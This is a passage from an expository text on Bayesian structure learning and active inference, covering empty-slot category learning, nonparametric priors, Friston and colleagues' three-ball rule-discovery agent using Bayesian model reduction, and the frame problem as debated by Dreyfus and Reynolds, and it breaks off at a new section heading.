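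An empty slot fits every animal equally badly, which is what makes it useful. It gives each of the eight combinations of features a probability of about 1/8, or 0.125. Suppose the agent sees its first sturgeon, and the most similar animal it knows is the whale shark, which is colourful but otherwise the same. If the whale-shark slot gives each of its own features a probability of 90%, the likelihood of the sturgeon's features is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. With equal priors, the empty slot is the better explanation, so the agent starts to fill it with the sturgeon's features. If the whale-shark slot gave each feature only 80%, the likelihood would be 0.128, and the agent would take the sturgeon for an odd whale shark. (These percentages are only an illustration.)

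The agent saw 2,000 animals without ever learning whether it had identified one correctly. Smith and colleagues then tested it by having it name animals. It could also answer just "bird" or "fish" if it was unsure. They ran each simulation eight times:

| What the agent had to learn | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One animal (the sturgeon) | 100% |
| Two animals (the parakeet and the minnow) | 98.75% on average |
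| All four birds | 92.5% to 98.8% in six runs, 72.5% in two |
| All eight animals, already knowing birds from fish | 93% to 98% in seven runs, 84.4% in one |
| All eight animals, starting from nothing | 81% on average |

The agent learned the sturgeon category after about 50 observations. In the two poor runs with the birds, it merged two kinds of bird into one category. For example, it learned a single category of large birds and mistook most parrots for hawks.

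The agent didn't fill slots needlessly when it already knew most of the animals. One agent that knew seven animals saw only those for 80 trials, and its eighth slot stayed empty. When it then saw a hawk for the first time, it filled the slot within 20 trials. Agents that started without knowing any animals were more likely to fill slots they didn't need, and Smith and colleagues used Bayesian model reduction, a way to score simpler versions of a fitted model, to find slots they could empty again. This recovered the right number of animals in 45 to 80 of 100 runs when there were four to seven animals, but in none when there were two or three.

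Smith and colleagues call this "effective" expansion, because the agent uses more of its slots but never gains any. They fixed the number of slots and the features in advance, and say that later models should learn both. The theory also predicts that brains hold unused groups of neurons in reserve. Smith and colleagues know of no direct evidence for this, although some synapses stay silent until new learning requires them.

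### More categories than slots

In *Structure Learning in Predictive Processing Needs Revision*, Rutar, de Wolff and colleagues (2022) object that filling a spare slot is still ordinary Bayesian learning, because the agent only adjusts the probabilities attached to a hypothesis it already had. They prove that such an agent must eventually fail in one of two ways.

In the proof, a hypothesis represents a category if it is the most probable hypothesis for every member of that category. *Category conflation* occurs when one hypothesis represents two different categories. Someone who can't tell ducks from geese might class them all as "gucks". *Cognitive blindness* occurs when no hypothesis represents a category. Someone who knows only flamingos, geese and swans might take an ostrich for any of the three, depending on the distance and the light.

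Now suppose that the world contains more categories than the agent has hypotheses. If some category has no hypothesis that represents it, the agent cannot recognize that category. If every category has one, then by the pigeonhole principle at least two categories must share a hypothesis, and the agent cannot tell them apart. Rutar and colleagues assume perfect classification to keep the proof simple, but say that their conclusion doesn't depend on it.

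The proof is valid, but its assumption needs more support than Rutar and colleagues give it. They point out that people have to learn a huge number of animals, tools, words and faces, and that new categories keep appearing, such as neutrinos and bitcoin. They argue that even if evolution had supplied the right number of slots for one period, people couldn't represent categories that appeared later. But an empty slot isn't reserved for any particular category. Evolution would only have to supply enough slots, and someone who learned ten new categories a day for 80 years would need about 292,000. A person's brain is also finite, so the proof applies to people too if the world has enough categories. Rutar and colleagues accept that people conflate and overlook categories, but argue that people don't stay stuck. An agent needn't stay stuck either, as long as it has spare slots.

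An agent can also conflate categories when it has enough slots. Smith and colleagues' agent merged parrots with hawks even though it had a slot for every animal. It had formed a vague category too early and then assigned it animals that belonged in other categories.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what a slot can represent. An empty slot in the animal model can come to represent a sturgeon but not a bitcoin, because the model can describe things only by size, colour, and wings or gills. It also can't learn to tell a duck from a goose if they differ only in neck length. More slots wouldn't help, because the model needs a new variable.

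### Ten changes to a model's structure

Rutar and colleagues use the term "structure learning proper" for changes to a model that Bayesian updating of its parameters can't explain on its own. They treat a generative model as a network of variables, each with a set of possible values, joined by causal links. They list ten minimal changes, with an example of each from human learning:

| Change | To a variable | To a value of a variable | To a causal link |
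|---|---|---|---|
| Add | A child learns that bacteria exist | A headmaster learns that a fist bump is a greeting | Students learn that unstable air causes thunder |
| Remove | A child stops believing in Santa Claus | A wrongly learned word fades from disuse | Someone concludes that watering doesn't affect the colour of aloe vera |
| Merge | Physicists discover that "temperature" and "energy" are the same thing | A listener decides that two sounds are both "r" | |
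| Split | Psychologists separate sex from gender | A culture begins to distinguish blue from green | |

Merging two values is much easier to compute than splitting one. To merge them, the model adds their priors and averages their likelihoods, weighted by those priors. Suppose the prior is 0.3 for a duck and 0.1 for a goose, and a long neck has a probability of 0.1 for ducks and 0.9 for geese. The merged value has a prior of 0.4, and its probability of a long neck is (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 0.4, or 0.3. Many different pairs of birds would give the same 0.4 and 0.3, so to split the merged value the learner needs further evidence, such as a record of which long-necked birds also honked.

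Rutar and colleagues suggest when each change might happen. For instance, a learner might split a value whose members vary too much, or add a link that makes the observations considerably more probable. They offer these conditions only as illustrations and say that finding the actual conditions would take a body of research.

### Categories without a maximum

Statisticians already had models with no fixed number of categories. *Bayesian nonparametrics* lets the number of categories or causes grow with the data. Its best-known example, the Chinese restaurant process, takes its name from an imaginary restaurant with endless tables. Each new customer either joins an occupied table, with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new one. The customers stand for observations and the tables for categories. After n observations, the probability that the next one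 belongs to a new category is

c / (c + n)

where c, the *concentration*, sets how readily the model expects new categories. An existing category with m members has a probability of m / (c + n). If c is 1 and the learner has seen six ducks and four geese, the next animal is a duck with probability 6/11, a goose with probability 4/11 and something new with probability 1/11.

The learner then combines these priors with what it sees. Suppose the next animal is an ostrich, and its features have a likelihood of 0.001 if it is a duck, 0.005 if it is a goose and 0.05 if it belongs to a new category. Multiplying by the priors and rescaling gives the new category a probability of 66%. The expected number of categories keeps growing as more animals appear, but slowly. Before considering the animals' features, a learner with a concentration of 1 expects about 3 categories among ten animals, 7.5 among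 a thousand and 14 among a million.

The pigeonhole argument doesn't apply to this learner, because its number of categories has no limit. The learner still uses only Bayes' rule. Its prior gives every possible number of categories a probability above zero, as if Smith and colleagues' agent had endless empty slots. So a learner can keep gaining categories through Bayesian updating alone if its prior allows for them.

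Rutar and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't enough. One is that, as far as they know, nonparametric models can add, remove, merge and split values but can't discover new variables or change causal links. But in *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes* (2006), Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani had already described a model that infers how many hidden causes lie behind a set of observations and which observations each cause affects. In the table's terms, those causes are variables and their effects are links. The model's designers still decided what form a cause could take.

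The other reason is that nonparametric models change only when doing so makes future observations more probable, while people may also care how informative an explanation is. This is a fair objection to the Chinese restaurant process as a description of human learning, but it doesn't limit what a Bayesian learner can do. Smith and colleagues also say it is less clear how a brain could carry out nonparametric inference. They say their own model needs only connections that strengthen when a category and a feature occur together.

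### Fodor's challenge and hypotheses not yet considered

Fodor argued that nobody can acquire a basic concept by testing hypotheses, and his argument applies even to a learner with endless categories. Such a learner can learn "sturgeon" as "large, grey and with gills", but it can't learn "grey" this way unless it can already represent grey. Fodor concluded that people learn only concepts built out of others, and that the basic ones must be innate.

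Smith and colleagues' agent fits this description. Its empty slots let it learn combinations of features, but it already has the features at the start. Wood and colleagues' model can discover a hidden cause that nobody has described to it, but it identifies that cause only by its effects on things the model already observes.

Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition: What's Built In After All?*, answers Fodor in the same way as the typewriter example, by distinguishing the hypotheses a learner could represent from those it has considered. On this view, a child who thinks of sturgeons for the first time has learned something new, even though the child's mind could always have represented them.

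This answer makes learning possible, but it doesn't explain how a learner finds the right hypothesis among the often enormous number it could represent. With three yes-or-no features there are 8 kinds of animal, and 256 ways to choose which of them a category covers. With 20 features there are about a million kinds, and the number of possible categories has more than 300,000 digits, so no learner could check them all. Bayes' rule compares hypotheses once a learner has thought of them, but it doesn't determine which ones the learner will think of. That depends on how the learner searches, and the adults who barely revised their first idea about the blicket machine show how much the search can matter.

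The distinction also doesn't explain what sets the outer limit on what a learner can represent. *Model averaging, optimal inference, and habit formation* considers the answer that natural selection shaped the range of models an organism can form, and calls it true but unsatisfying. That answer doesn't explain how someone arrives at a new model during their lifetime, let alone during an experiment.

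### Noticing that a model has failed

One way to keep the whole process Bayesian is to put theories at the upper levels of a hierarchical model. *The Structure and Dynamics of Scientific Theories* (Henderson, Goodman and colleagues, 2010) applies this approach to scientific change. A general theory at a higher level determines which specific theories are possible below it and how probable each one is. For example, the general theory might be that diseases cause symptoms, and a specific theory would state which disease causes which symptom. Evidence against all the specific theories that a general theory allows also counts against the general theory, and shifts belief to another one. In the same way, a learner can infer whether a tree, a ring or some other form best describes how a set of things is related.

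This can explain quite radical changes of mind, because a new general theory brings a family of specific theories with it. But the top level still needs a prior, as in the marble model. If that prior leaves out the correct general theory, belief moves to the best of the wrong ones.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argue in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good statisticians handle this outside Bayesian updating. They use Bayes' rule to fit a model, then check it by comparing the real data with data the fitted model would produce. If the two differ in ways that matter, the statisticians build a better model. The failed model needn't have assigned any probability to its replacement.

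The traveller from the railway example could use such a check. Suppose all twenty trains are late because of a strike, which the traveller hasn't thought of. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the timetable is outdated rather than the service running as usual rise to about 11 billion to one. But even with an outdated timetable, only 80% of trains should be late, so the chance of twenty late trains in a row is 1.2%. The check therefore shows that even the better hypothesis fits the evidence poorly, which the posterior doesn't show because it only compares the two hypotheses with each other.

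Now suppose the traveller thinks of a strike, gives it a tenth of the outdated timetable's prior, and expects a strike to delay 99% of trains. The observations of the same twenty trains are about 71 times as likely under a strike as under an outdated timetable, so the strike becomes the more probable explanation by about 7 to 1. The traveller used Bayes' rule to calculate these odds, but had to think of a strike and choose its prior by other means.

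An empty slot builds a crude version of this check into the model. Because it makes no specific predictions, it becomes the best explanation when all the specific ones fit the data badly enough. A mind could also use other signals. Servajean and Wiese (2024), in *Processing Fluency and Predictive Processing*, propose that a brain could use how easy or difficult processing is to judge whether it needs to change the structure of its model.

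Such a change is hard to observe in people. Rutar, Colizoli and colleagues (2023), in *Differentiating between Bayesian parameter learning and structure learning*, asked 30 adults to predict which way a striped pattern would tilt. At first, a square or a diamond predicted the tilt correctly 80% of the time, and a tone that accompanied half the trials predicted nothing. Later, the tone reversed what the shapes predicted. The researchers expected participants to improve gradually in the first phase, as they adjusted the probabilities in an existing model, and then suddenly in the second, when they added the link to the tone. Instead, learning was more gradual in the second phase. The researchers suggest that participants may have built several models during the first phase and only adjusted one of them in the second. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so gradual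 or sudden improvement isn't yet a reliable sign of either kind of learning.

### Models that add their own parts

Smith and colleagues don't appear to have answered the pigeonhole argument directly, but two of them, Parr and Friston, later helped develop a model that does grow. In *Supervised structure learning* (2023), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues start with a minimal model and, after each observation, consider adding a value to a variable, a new way for a variable to change over time, or a new variable. They keep the addition if it makes the observation more probable without making observations less informative about their hidden causes.

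Friston and colleagues first applied this to handwritten digits. They labelled each training image with its digit, but the model had to discover the styles in which people write each one. After 2,048 examples of each digit, it had found about 50 common styles for most digits and about 16 for the digit 1. It then identified about 96% of new images correctly, compared with over 99% for the best methods. But they assumed that there were 128 possible styles. Under their prior, the probability that the next image shows a new style is 61% once the model has found 50 styles, and zero once it has found 128. The model's tables therefore grow as it learns, but only up to a maximum set by the prior in this demonstration. They note that a nonparametric prior could remove this limit.

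A second demonstration comes closer to what Rutar and colleagues asked for. The model observed three shapes on a nine-by-nine grid and learned to represent vertical position, horizontal position and shape as separate variables, each with the right number of values. It then moved the shapes to learn what it hadn't seen, and after about 300 trials it reliably brought each one to the position that earned a reward.

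This worked only because the researchers presented everything in a careful order. They showed the model the first shape standing still in each vertical position, then moving up and down, then in new horizontal positions, and only then showed it the other shapes. Once the model has added a variable, it can't add new values to the earlier ones. So if it had been shown a tenth vertical position after learning about shapes, it couldn't have added it to the vertical positions it already had. A child, by contrast, can still learn a new colour after learning to tell dogs from cats. Friston and colleagues conclude that the problem of learning structure is a problem of how to teach it, and suggest that the natural order of events often provides much of the teaching.

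Other models can grow without such a strict curriculum, but only in particular ways. The navigating agent in *Exploring and Learning Structure* (2024) adds a state to its map for each place it expects to be able to reach, even before visiting it. The game-playing model in *AXIOM* (2025) adds components when its existing ones explain the data poorly, up to a maximum that its designers set. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* describes models that assemble themselves from data in minutes, but acknowledges that the designer has to find out how much exposure is enough by trial and error.

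At least one proposal, *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023), responds to Rutar and colleagues by name. It accepts that predictive processing needs a way to learn new structure, and suggests that a brain could form new causes by binding known ones and then keep the useful ones. This would add causes to a model, but only of the kind Fodor already allowed, because each new cause is a combination of old ones.

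More recent work also accepts that adjusting a fixed model isn't enough. *Cognitive Flexibility as a Latent Structural Operator for Bayesian State Estimation* (2026) argues that if a model's structure can't represent the true dynamics of the world, no change to its parameters can restore accurate prediction. It proposes switching to another structure from a given set. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, likewise distinguish selecting a model's structure from learning its parameters. The conditions under which people add a variable or split a category are still as unclear as they were in 2022.

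## Discovering the rule of the three-ball game

An agent that can change the structure of its model can find the right structure much more quickly if it chooses its observations well. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that chooses its observations for this purpose. The agent plays a game and knows everything about it except the rule for winning.

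### The game

Each trial has three balls, one on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. Each is randomly red, green or blue. The agent can look at only one ball at a time. It can choose a colour wherever it is looking, and then learns whether its choice was correct. After five moves, a new trial begins with new balls.

The colour of the centre ball determines which ball the agent should copy. If the centre ball is red, the agent should choose the colour of the left ball, and if it is blue, the colour of the right ball. If it is green, the agent should choose green, the centre ball's own colour.

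An agent that knows the rule looks at the centre ball, then at the ball it has to copy, and chooses that colour for the rest of the trial. If the agent could see all three balls at once, it could learn the rule by repetition, because there are only 108 combinations of ball colours and responses, and any given one has a 99% chance of turning up within 500 random trials. But the agent sees only one ball at a time, so it has to learn where to look as well as what to answer. If it sees a red ball on the left, for example, it can't know what to choose until it knows the colour in the centre.

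### Cutting the possible rules to 81

The agent starts with 81 candidate rules, one of which is true. Friston and colleagues reached this number by adding assumptions about what a rule can be. There are 432 possible situations, which combine 27 arrangements of the balls, four places the agent can look (a starting point or one of the balls), and four responses (three colours or no choice).

| Assumption added | Rules left | Bits needed to single one out |
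|---|---|---|
| In each situation, the response is either always correct or always incorrect | 2^432 | 432 |
| For each arrangement of balls, exactly one combination of gaze and response is correct | 2^108 | 108 |
| The correct colour is always the colour of one of the three balls, though which one may depend on the whole arrangement | 3^27 (7.6 trillion) | 42.8 |
| The colour of a single ball, the cue, determines which ball to copy | 81 | 6.3 |

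A bit is the most information that one yes-or-no answer can provide. The last number is 81 (3 × 3^3) because any of the three balls could be the cue, and each of its three colours could point to any of the three balls.

Some of the 81 rules are duplicates. "Always copy the left ball" appears three times, once for each possible cue, and so do the equivalent rules for the centre and right balls. Friston and colleagues count 79 distinct rules, but their definition seems to give 75.

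The sets also aren't fully nested, even though each is smaller than the last. In the game, the correct colour is correct wherever the agent is looking. The second assumption allows only one correct combination of gaze and response, so taken literally it excludes the true rule. The later sets include the rule again because their assumptions ignore gaze. This didn't affect the simulations, which used only the final 81 rules, but it shows that a plausible assumption can easily exclude the true rule.

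Without any such assumptions, the agent couldn't generalise. If all 2^432 rules were equally probable, an agent that had learned the answer in 431 situations would still have to guess in the last one.

### Scoring simpler models without refitting

Bayesian model reduction lets the agent compare the rules by fitting a single model and calculating the other models' scores from it, instead of fitting a separate model for each rule.

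Suppose someone tosses a coin eight times and gets eight heads. The full model allows the coin's chance of heads, θ, to be anything from 0 to 1, with a flat prior whose density is 1 everywhere. After eight heads, the posterior density is 9θ^8. A simpler model assumes that the coin is fair, so that θ is exactly ½. Its evidence relative to the full model is the posterior density at ½ divided by the prior density there:

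9 × (½)^8 / 1 = 9/256 ≈ 0.035

The eight heads are therefore about 28 times as probable under the full model as under the fair-coin model. Calculating each probability separately gives the same answer, because eight heads have a probability of 1/9 under the full model and 1/256 with a fair coin. The shortcut avoids refitting because it needs only the full model's prior and posterior.

The evidence can also favour the simpler model. After four heads and four tails, the posterior density at ½ is 2.46, so the evidence favours a fair coin by about 2.5 to 1. The full model fits less well on average because it assigns some probability to strongly biased coins, which would rarely produce such an even result.

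Statisticians call this shortcut the Savage–Dickey density ratio. *Bayesian hypothesis testing for psychologists* (Wagenmakers, Lodewyckx and colleagues, 2010) applies it to someone who answers nine out of ten true-or-false questions correctly, and finds evidence of about 9 to 1 against guessing.

Friston, Parr and Zeidman (2018), in *Bayesian model reduction*, describe a general version for models that differ only in their priors:

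evidence for reduced model / evidence for full model = average of (reduced prior / full prior)

The average is taken over the full model's posterior. One demonstration fitted a model with twenty causes to data generated from ten. The procedure scored thousands of smaller versions of that model in a few seconds. It removed all ten spurious causes, along with one real cause whose effect was too weak to detect.

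The method can only compare models whose parameters are all already in the full model. It can reduce the coin model to a fair coin, but not to a coin whose next toss depends on the last, because the full model has no parameter for that dependence. The digit-reading model that Friston and colleagues built in 2023 needed a separate process to add new parts.

In the three-ball game, the full model is a table that counts how often each situation has led to each kind of feedback. Its prior is the average of the 81 rules, which makes the chance that a colour is correct equal to the share of balls with that colour. If two balls are red and one is blue, the chance for red is two thirds. Each rule is a reduced version of the table in which some counts start at or near zero. The agent updates only the full table, and model reduction converts the counts into a probability for each rule.

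### Choosing moves that separate rival rules

The agent chooses each move by its expected free energy, which here includes three kinds of information gain. Active inference already included information about hidden states (the colours of the balls) and parameters (the entries in the table). The study adds information about models (which of the 81 rules is true). To calculate this, the agent predicts the outcome of a move, adds that outcome to its counts, and uses model reduction to work out how much the probabilities of the rules would change.

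Suppose only two rules remain, and they are equally probable. They differ only when the centre ball is blue. The correct choice is then the colour of the right ball under one rule and the colour of the left ball under the other. If the left ball is red and the right ball is green, choosing green is correct under the first rule and incorrect under the second. The feedback would therefore identify the true rule, providing ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information. Choosing blue is incorrect under both rules, so the feedback would not help distinguish them. An agent curious only about the entries in its table might still choose blue if it had rarely tried blue in that situation.

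Friston and colleagues switched off the agent's preferences while it searches for the rule, so wrong answers carry no penalty in this phase. The preferences it uses later assign 2 nats to a correct answer, −6 to an incorrect one and 0 to no answer. With those preferences, a guess among three equally likely colours would be worth ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 6, or −3.3 nats. A yes-or-no answer can provide at most 0.69 nats of information, so curiosity alone would not make up for the expected loss. An agent with these preferences from the start would probably never guess and never learn the rule, like the AIXI agent that never tries action B.

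The agent commits to a rule once the log odds in the rule's favour exceed 16 nats, or about 9 million to 1. It then replaces its table with the one for that rule, turns its preferences back on, and plans two moves ahead. In the game that Friston and colleagues describe in detail, this happened on trial 18. The agent had guessed on almost every move until then, and it made no mistakes afterwards.

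They compare this change to an "aha moment". *Active Inference, Curiosity and Insight* (2017) had already simulated such moments with the three-ball game. Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, also reproduced sudden jumps in behaviour and confidence, using model reduction in a card-sorting task. In the three-ball agent, evidence for the winning rule builds up over many trials, so much of the suddenness comes from the threshold.

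The threshold also creates a problem with the duplicate rules. If the true rule were "always copy the left ball", its three copies would predict the same answers, so none could have a probability above one third. Unless the designers removed the duplicates, the agent could never commit to this rule, which is one of the simplest in its set.

### Results over 64 games

Friston and colleagues ran 64 games with the same rule but different balls. The agent most often found the rule after about 14 trials, but it needed nine in a couple of games and more than 40 in some others. Its average score (correct answers minus incorrect ones) was 150. An agent that knew the rule from the start would average about 213 over 64 trials, because it could give four correct answers when the centre ball was green and three otherwise.

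The researchers then replayed the same games without some or all of the information gain. With none, the agent acted at random. It failed to find the rule in about half the games, and its average score fell to 51. With information gain about the ball colours only, it averaged 89 points and 28.5 trials to find the rule, compared with 19.4 trials for the full agent. The full agent was faster in all but seven games. The trial averages depend partly on the researchers' choice to count each failure as 64 trials.

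Information gain about models, the new part of the method, made less difference on its own. Removing only this part raised the number of failures from one to three. Most of the improvement from 28.5 to 19.4 trials therefore probably came from curiosity about the table's entries, which earlier active-inference agents already had. Information gain about models helps most near the end, when only a few rules are left. In the game where the full agent committed to a rule on trial 18, the agent without it still couldn't decide between two rules after 32 trials.

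Random behaviour is also a weak baseline. Friston and colleagues didn't test other learning algorithms on the game, and although they suggest asking people to play it, they have no human results. The simulations show that seeking information helps this agent, but not that the agent learns as quickly or flexibly as a person.

The full agent failed once, when it committed to the wrong rule after only six trials. Friston and colleagues compare this to the tendency of people with schizophrenia to jump to conclusions, and say that such errors should be rare with a high enough threshold. But a well-calibrated agent that waited for odds of 9 million to 1 before committing would make this mistake about once in 9 million games, so one mistake in 64 games suggests that the agent is overconfident.

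The error must have come from balls the agent hadn't seen or from approximations in its calculations, because the true rule correctly predicts every answer once the agent knows the colours of the balls. Model reduction gives exact scores only if the full model's posterior is exact, and this agent approximates the posterior by treating its beliefs about the balls and about the table as independent.

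A wrong commitment may also be hard to undo. Friston and colleagues mention multiplying the chosen rule's counts by a large number, such as 512, to stop the agent from exploring further. A few contradictory answers would then barely change the agent's beliefs, and it would be slow to notice if the rule changed.

### How much of the discovery the designers made

The study is a good reply to the objection that a mind built to minimise surprise will only look for confirmation. The agent chooses moves that could eliminate rules it considers probable, and it makes many wrong guesses. The study is a weaker reply to the objection that a Bayesian learner's designer supplies every hypothesis, because here the designers did. Identifying one of 2^432 possible rules takes 432 bits of information, while identifying one of the 81 rules the designers supplied takes 6.3. By this measure, the designers' assumptions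 provided more than 98% of the information needed to identify the rule before the agent made its first move.

This measure overstates their contribution because it treats all 2^432 rules as equally plausible. Almost all of them are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would consider. A prior that favoured simple rules, as AIXI's does, would give the true rule far more weight.

Friston and colleagues generated the 81 rules with a procedure instead of writing them by hand. It first looks for a choice whose options match something the agent can observe, such as colours, and then for a cue that could determine which observation to match. The same procedure could generate rules for other games with a similar structure. The researchers suggest biology provides comparable assumptions. For example, people use the same retinal cells to see the colour of a cue and the colour of a response, which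 makes it natural to match the two.

Still, the assumptions exclude some very simple rules, such as "red is always correct", because all 81 rules involve copying a ball. If that were the true rule, the agent would compare 81 wrong rules and might commit to one of them. Like the traveller who hadn't thought of a strike, it doesn't check whether its best hypothesis is any good.

Model reduction could provide such a check with little extra computation, because it already scores each rule against the full table, just as it scored the fair coin against the full coin model. If even the best rule did much worse than the table, the true rule would probably be missing. But the agent decides when to commit to a rule by comparing the rules only with one another.

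Friston and colleagues acknowledge that their priors may exclude a rule that seems unlikely but is correct, and that this risk grows with each assumption. But without the last assumption, the agent would have to compare 7.6 trillion rules. The researchers suggest that an agent could divide the rules along separate dimensions and compare the options on each dimension in turn, instead of comparing every combination. In this game, it might decide which ball is the cue separately from what each colour means. It is difficult to find dimensions that the agent can judge almost independently.

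They also acknowledge that the agent already knows the rest of the game's model. It knows that there are three balls, that their colours stay the same throughout a trial, and what each of its actions does. It never has to pick out the balls in an image. They therefore say their method addresses only a small part of the challenge posed by ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar games that inspired the study. A person playing without instructions would also have to work out that the colours and positions of the balls matter, while the time of day and the previous trial's answer do not.

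## Deciding what is relevant in an open-ended situation

Unlike the agent in the three-ball game, people facing everyday problems don't start with a list of what could matter. Suppose someone wants to open a tin of paint, and a screwdriver is lying on the workbench. Its thin, stiff blade matters, but the colour of its handle and the day of the week don't. Most people see at once that the blade matters, without having to consider the handle or the day. The *frame problem* is to explain how a mind picks out what matters without first checking everything.

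### Dreyfus and the regress of contexts

The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a narrower version of this problem in 1969, for programs that reason by logic. Levering up the lid opens the tin and may bend the screwdriver, but changes almost nothing else. A program that works by strict deduction can't assume this, so someone has to specify that levering doesn't move the ladder or change the price of paint. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, there are 100,000 pairs of an action and a fact to cover, and hardly any are of interest.

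Philosophers then widened the problem. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose energy supply is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knows this but hasn't worked out that moving the wagon will move the bomb. Dennett's improved robots try to work out the side effects of their actions, but there are too many to check in time.

*Framing the predictive mind* (Reynolds, 2024) revives the version of this problem that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus pressed against early AI. Suppose a programmer adds the rule that to open a tin, one should look for something thin and stiff. The rule is wrong if the tin has a screw top or is on a shelf in a shop. So the program needs another rule to recognise which situation it is in, and that rule has to specify which features to look at. Which features matter depends on the wider situation, which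 takes yet another rule to recognise. Dreyfus called this "a regress of contexts".

Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they have bodies and skills. A person's reach, grip and strength limit what they can do with a thing, and practice trains them to see what a situation calls for. On this view, a decorator sees the screwdriver as something to lever with and doesn't need to consult any facts about tins. In studies by Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, chess masters played at their usual level even when they had to move very quickly while doing another mental task, such as counting. But Reynolds concedes that Dreyfus didn't explain in detail what causes this ability to see what a situation calls for. Learned expectations might be part of the mechanism, so the chess studies don't count against a Bayesian explanation.

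### Precision as a theory of relevance

Active-inference theorists answer that experience has already narrowed the options. In a hierarchical model, the higher-level belief "I am about to paint" makes some events and actions more probable at lower levels. Someone who has opened tins before expects the lid to lift when they pry it.

Precision then determines which prediction errors count. If the distributions are bell curves, the precision of a signal is one divided by its variance, and the best estimate is an average weighted by precision. Suppose a person expects that the lid hasn't moved, but it looks as if it has risen by 2 mm and feels as if it has risen by 1 mm. The same three numbers give different estimates in different conditions:

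| Conditions | Precision of the expectation (0 mm) | Precision of sight (2 mm) | Precision of touch (1 mm) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim shed, bare hands | 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.86 mm |
| Bright light, thick gloves | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.57 mm |

In the dim shed, touch matters most and sight hardly matters. In *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, Clark also uses precision to explain how the brain switches from one strategy to another as the task and context change.

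The agent also chooses what to do by scoring plans on their expected free energy. The screwdriver is relevant because a plan that uses it is likely to open the tin. The colour of the handle doesn't affect any plan's score.

In 2018, Linson, Clark and colleagues claimed that active inference "dissolves" the frame problem. They argued that nested priors solve the problem of relevance and that the probabilities in a generative model solve the logical version. A model can do this by linking each action only to what it affects. If levering is linked to the lid and the blade, everything else keeps the value it was expected to have, and nobody has to write 1,000 statements about what stays the same. This works only if the links are right, so a robot whose model has no link between the wagon and the bomb would still blow itself up.

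Andersen, Miller and Vervaeke (2022) combined predictive processing with Vervaeke's theory of *relevance realization*, the ability to home in on useful information and ignore the rest. According to *Exploring the Mind*, an interview with Vervaeke, they propose that trade-offs in precision weighting are central to this ability. These include trade-offs between exploiting what works and exploring alternatives, between focusing attention and spreading it, and between specialised and general skills. A person trying to lever off a stubborn lid, for instance, has to decide whether to keep levering or look for a better tool. Andersen and colleagues also propose that emotion helps set precision. Growing frustration might lower the person's confidence in levering and make them look for another tool.

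### Whether precision explains relevance

Reynolds objects that the claim that relevant things get high precision doesn't explain how the brain determines which things are relevant. If the brain gives the blade's stiffness a high weight because stiffness is relevant, it must already have worked out that stiffness is relevant. Reynolds worries that precision becomes a "magic modulator" that theorists can invoke whenever a mind attends to the right thing.

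A learner can avoid the circle by estimating precision from experience. Someone who has often misjudged distances in dim light can learn to trust their eyes less there, without first judging that sight is irrelevant. A learner can also discover which similarities matter. Dreyfus pointed out that everything resembles everything else in countless ways, so past success with one tool doesn't determine which other tools will work. But the toddlers in the training study that Kemp and colleagues modelled learned to rely on shape, and a person choosing tools could similarly learn that stiffness matters more than colour.

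A stronger objection is that precision is not the same as relevance. A clock on the workshop wall gives very precise information about the time, but that doesn't help to open the tin. People also notice things they associate with reward or punishment, even when they expect the signal to be unreliable. The clock is irrelevant because no plan for opening the tin depends on the time. Expected free energy can capture this, but only for plans the agent is already considering. With 50 objects in the shed and 10 things to do with each, there are 500 possible moves and 62.5 billion plans of four moves, so an agent that scored every plan would still be checking everything.

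Reynolds makes a similar point about the trade-offs. A general tendency to explore doesn't determine whether a person should search the drawer, ask a neighbour or turn the tin upside down. The need to keep the body healthy doesn't determine this either, since there are many ways to do that. Something has to generate the options before precision can weight them or expected free energy can score them.

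The philosopher C. S. Peirce called the formation of explanatory hypotheses *abduction*. In an example Reynolds uses, Sherlock Holmes sees a ventilation shaft and suspects a snake. Like the strike in the railway example, the snake has to occur to Holmes before he can use Bayes' rule to assess it. Reynolds objects that active-inference theorists often treat abduction as a form of Bayesian inference without showing that the two are equivalent. Even choosing among existing explanations may differ from Bayesian inference, because abduction ends in accepting one of them, while Bayes' rule only assigns probabilities.

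Reynolds also disputes Linson and colleagues' description of a habit as a response that ignores context. For Dreyfus, skilled people are adaptable because of their habits. For example, a decorator's habitual way of opening tins adjusts to a rusty rim or a dented lid. A fixed response would be easy to program, but it wouldn't explain this flexibility.

Some defenders reply by adding other theories to predictive processing, such as relevance realization or accounts of how living things maintain themselves. Reynolds welcomes this but says it gives up the claim that minimising prediction error explains all of cognition. That is a fair criticism of the strongest version of the theory, but it applies less to the more modest view that a mind uses learned shortcuts to propose options and then evaluates them by something like Bayesian inference. This view still needs an account of the shortcuts, and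 Reynolds notes that even sympathetic theorists accept that most active-inference models start with a search space someone has specified.

People find what is relevant even in situations that seem completely new to them, and a theory of all cognition has to explain how. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) applies this demanding test to a newer active-inference account that is meant to solve the problem. Success would be strong evidence that active inference is such a theory. The paper concludes that neither this account nor the earlier ones explain the ability adequately. It also concludes that every other framework in cognitive science has failed to explain it, so its findings don't favor a rival framework.

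Reynolds cited the limited flexibility of AI systems built on predictive processing as evidence against the theory. Large pretrained models now handle many unfamiliar tasks, but their designers didn't base them on active inference. Their success therefore weakens Dreyfus's argument that flexible intelligence needs a body more than it supports the active-inference account of relevance.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

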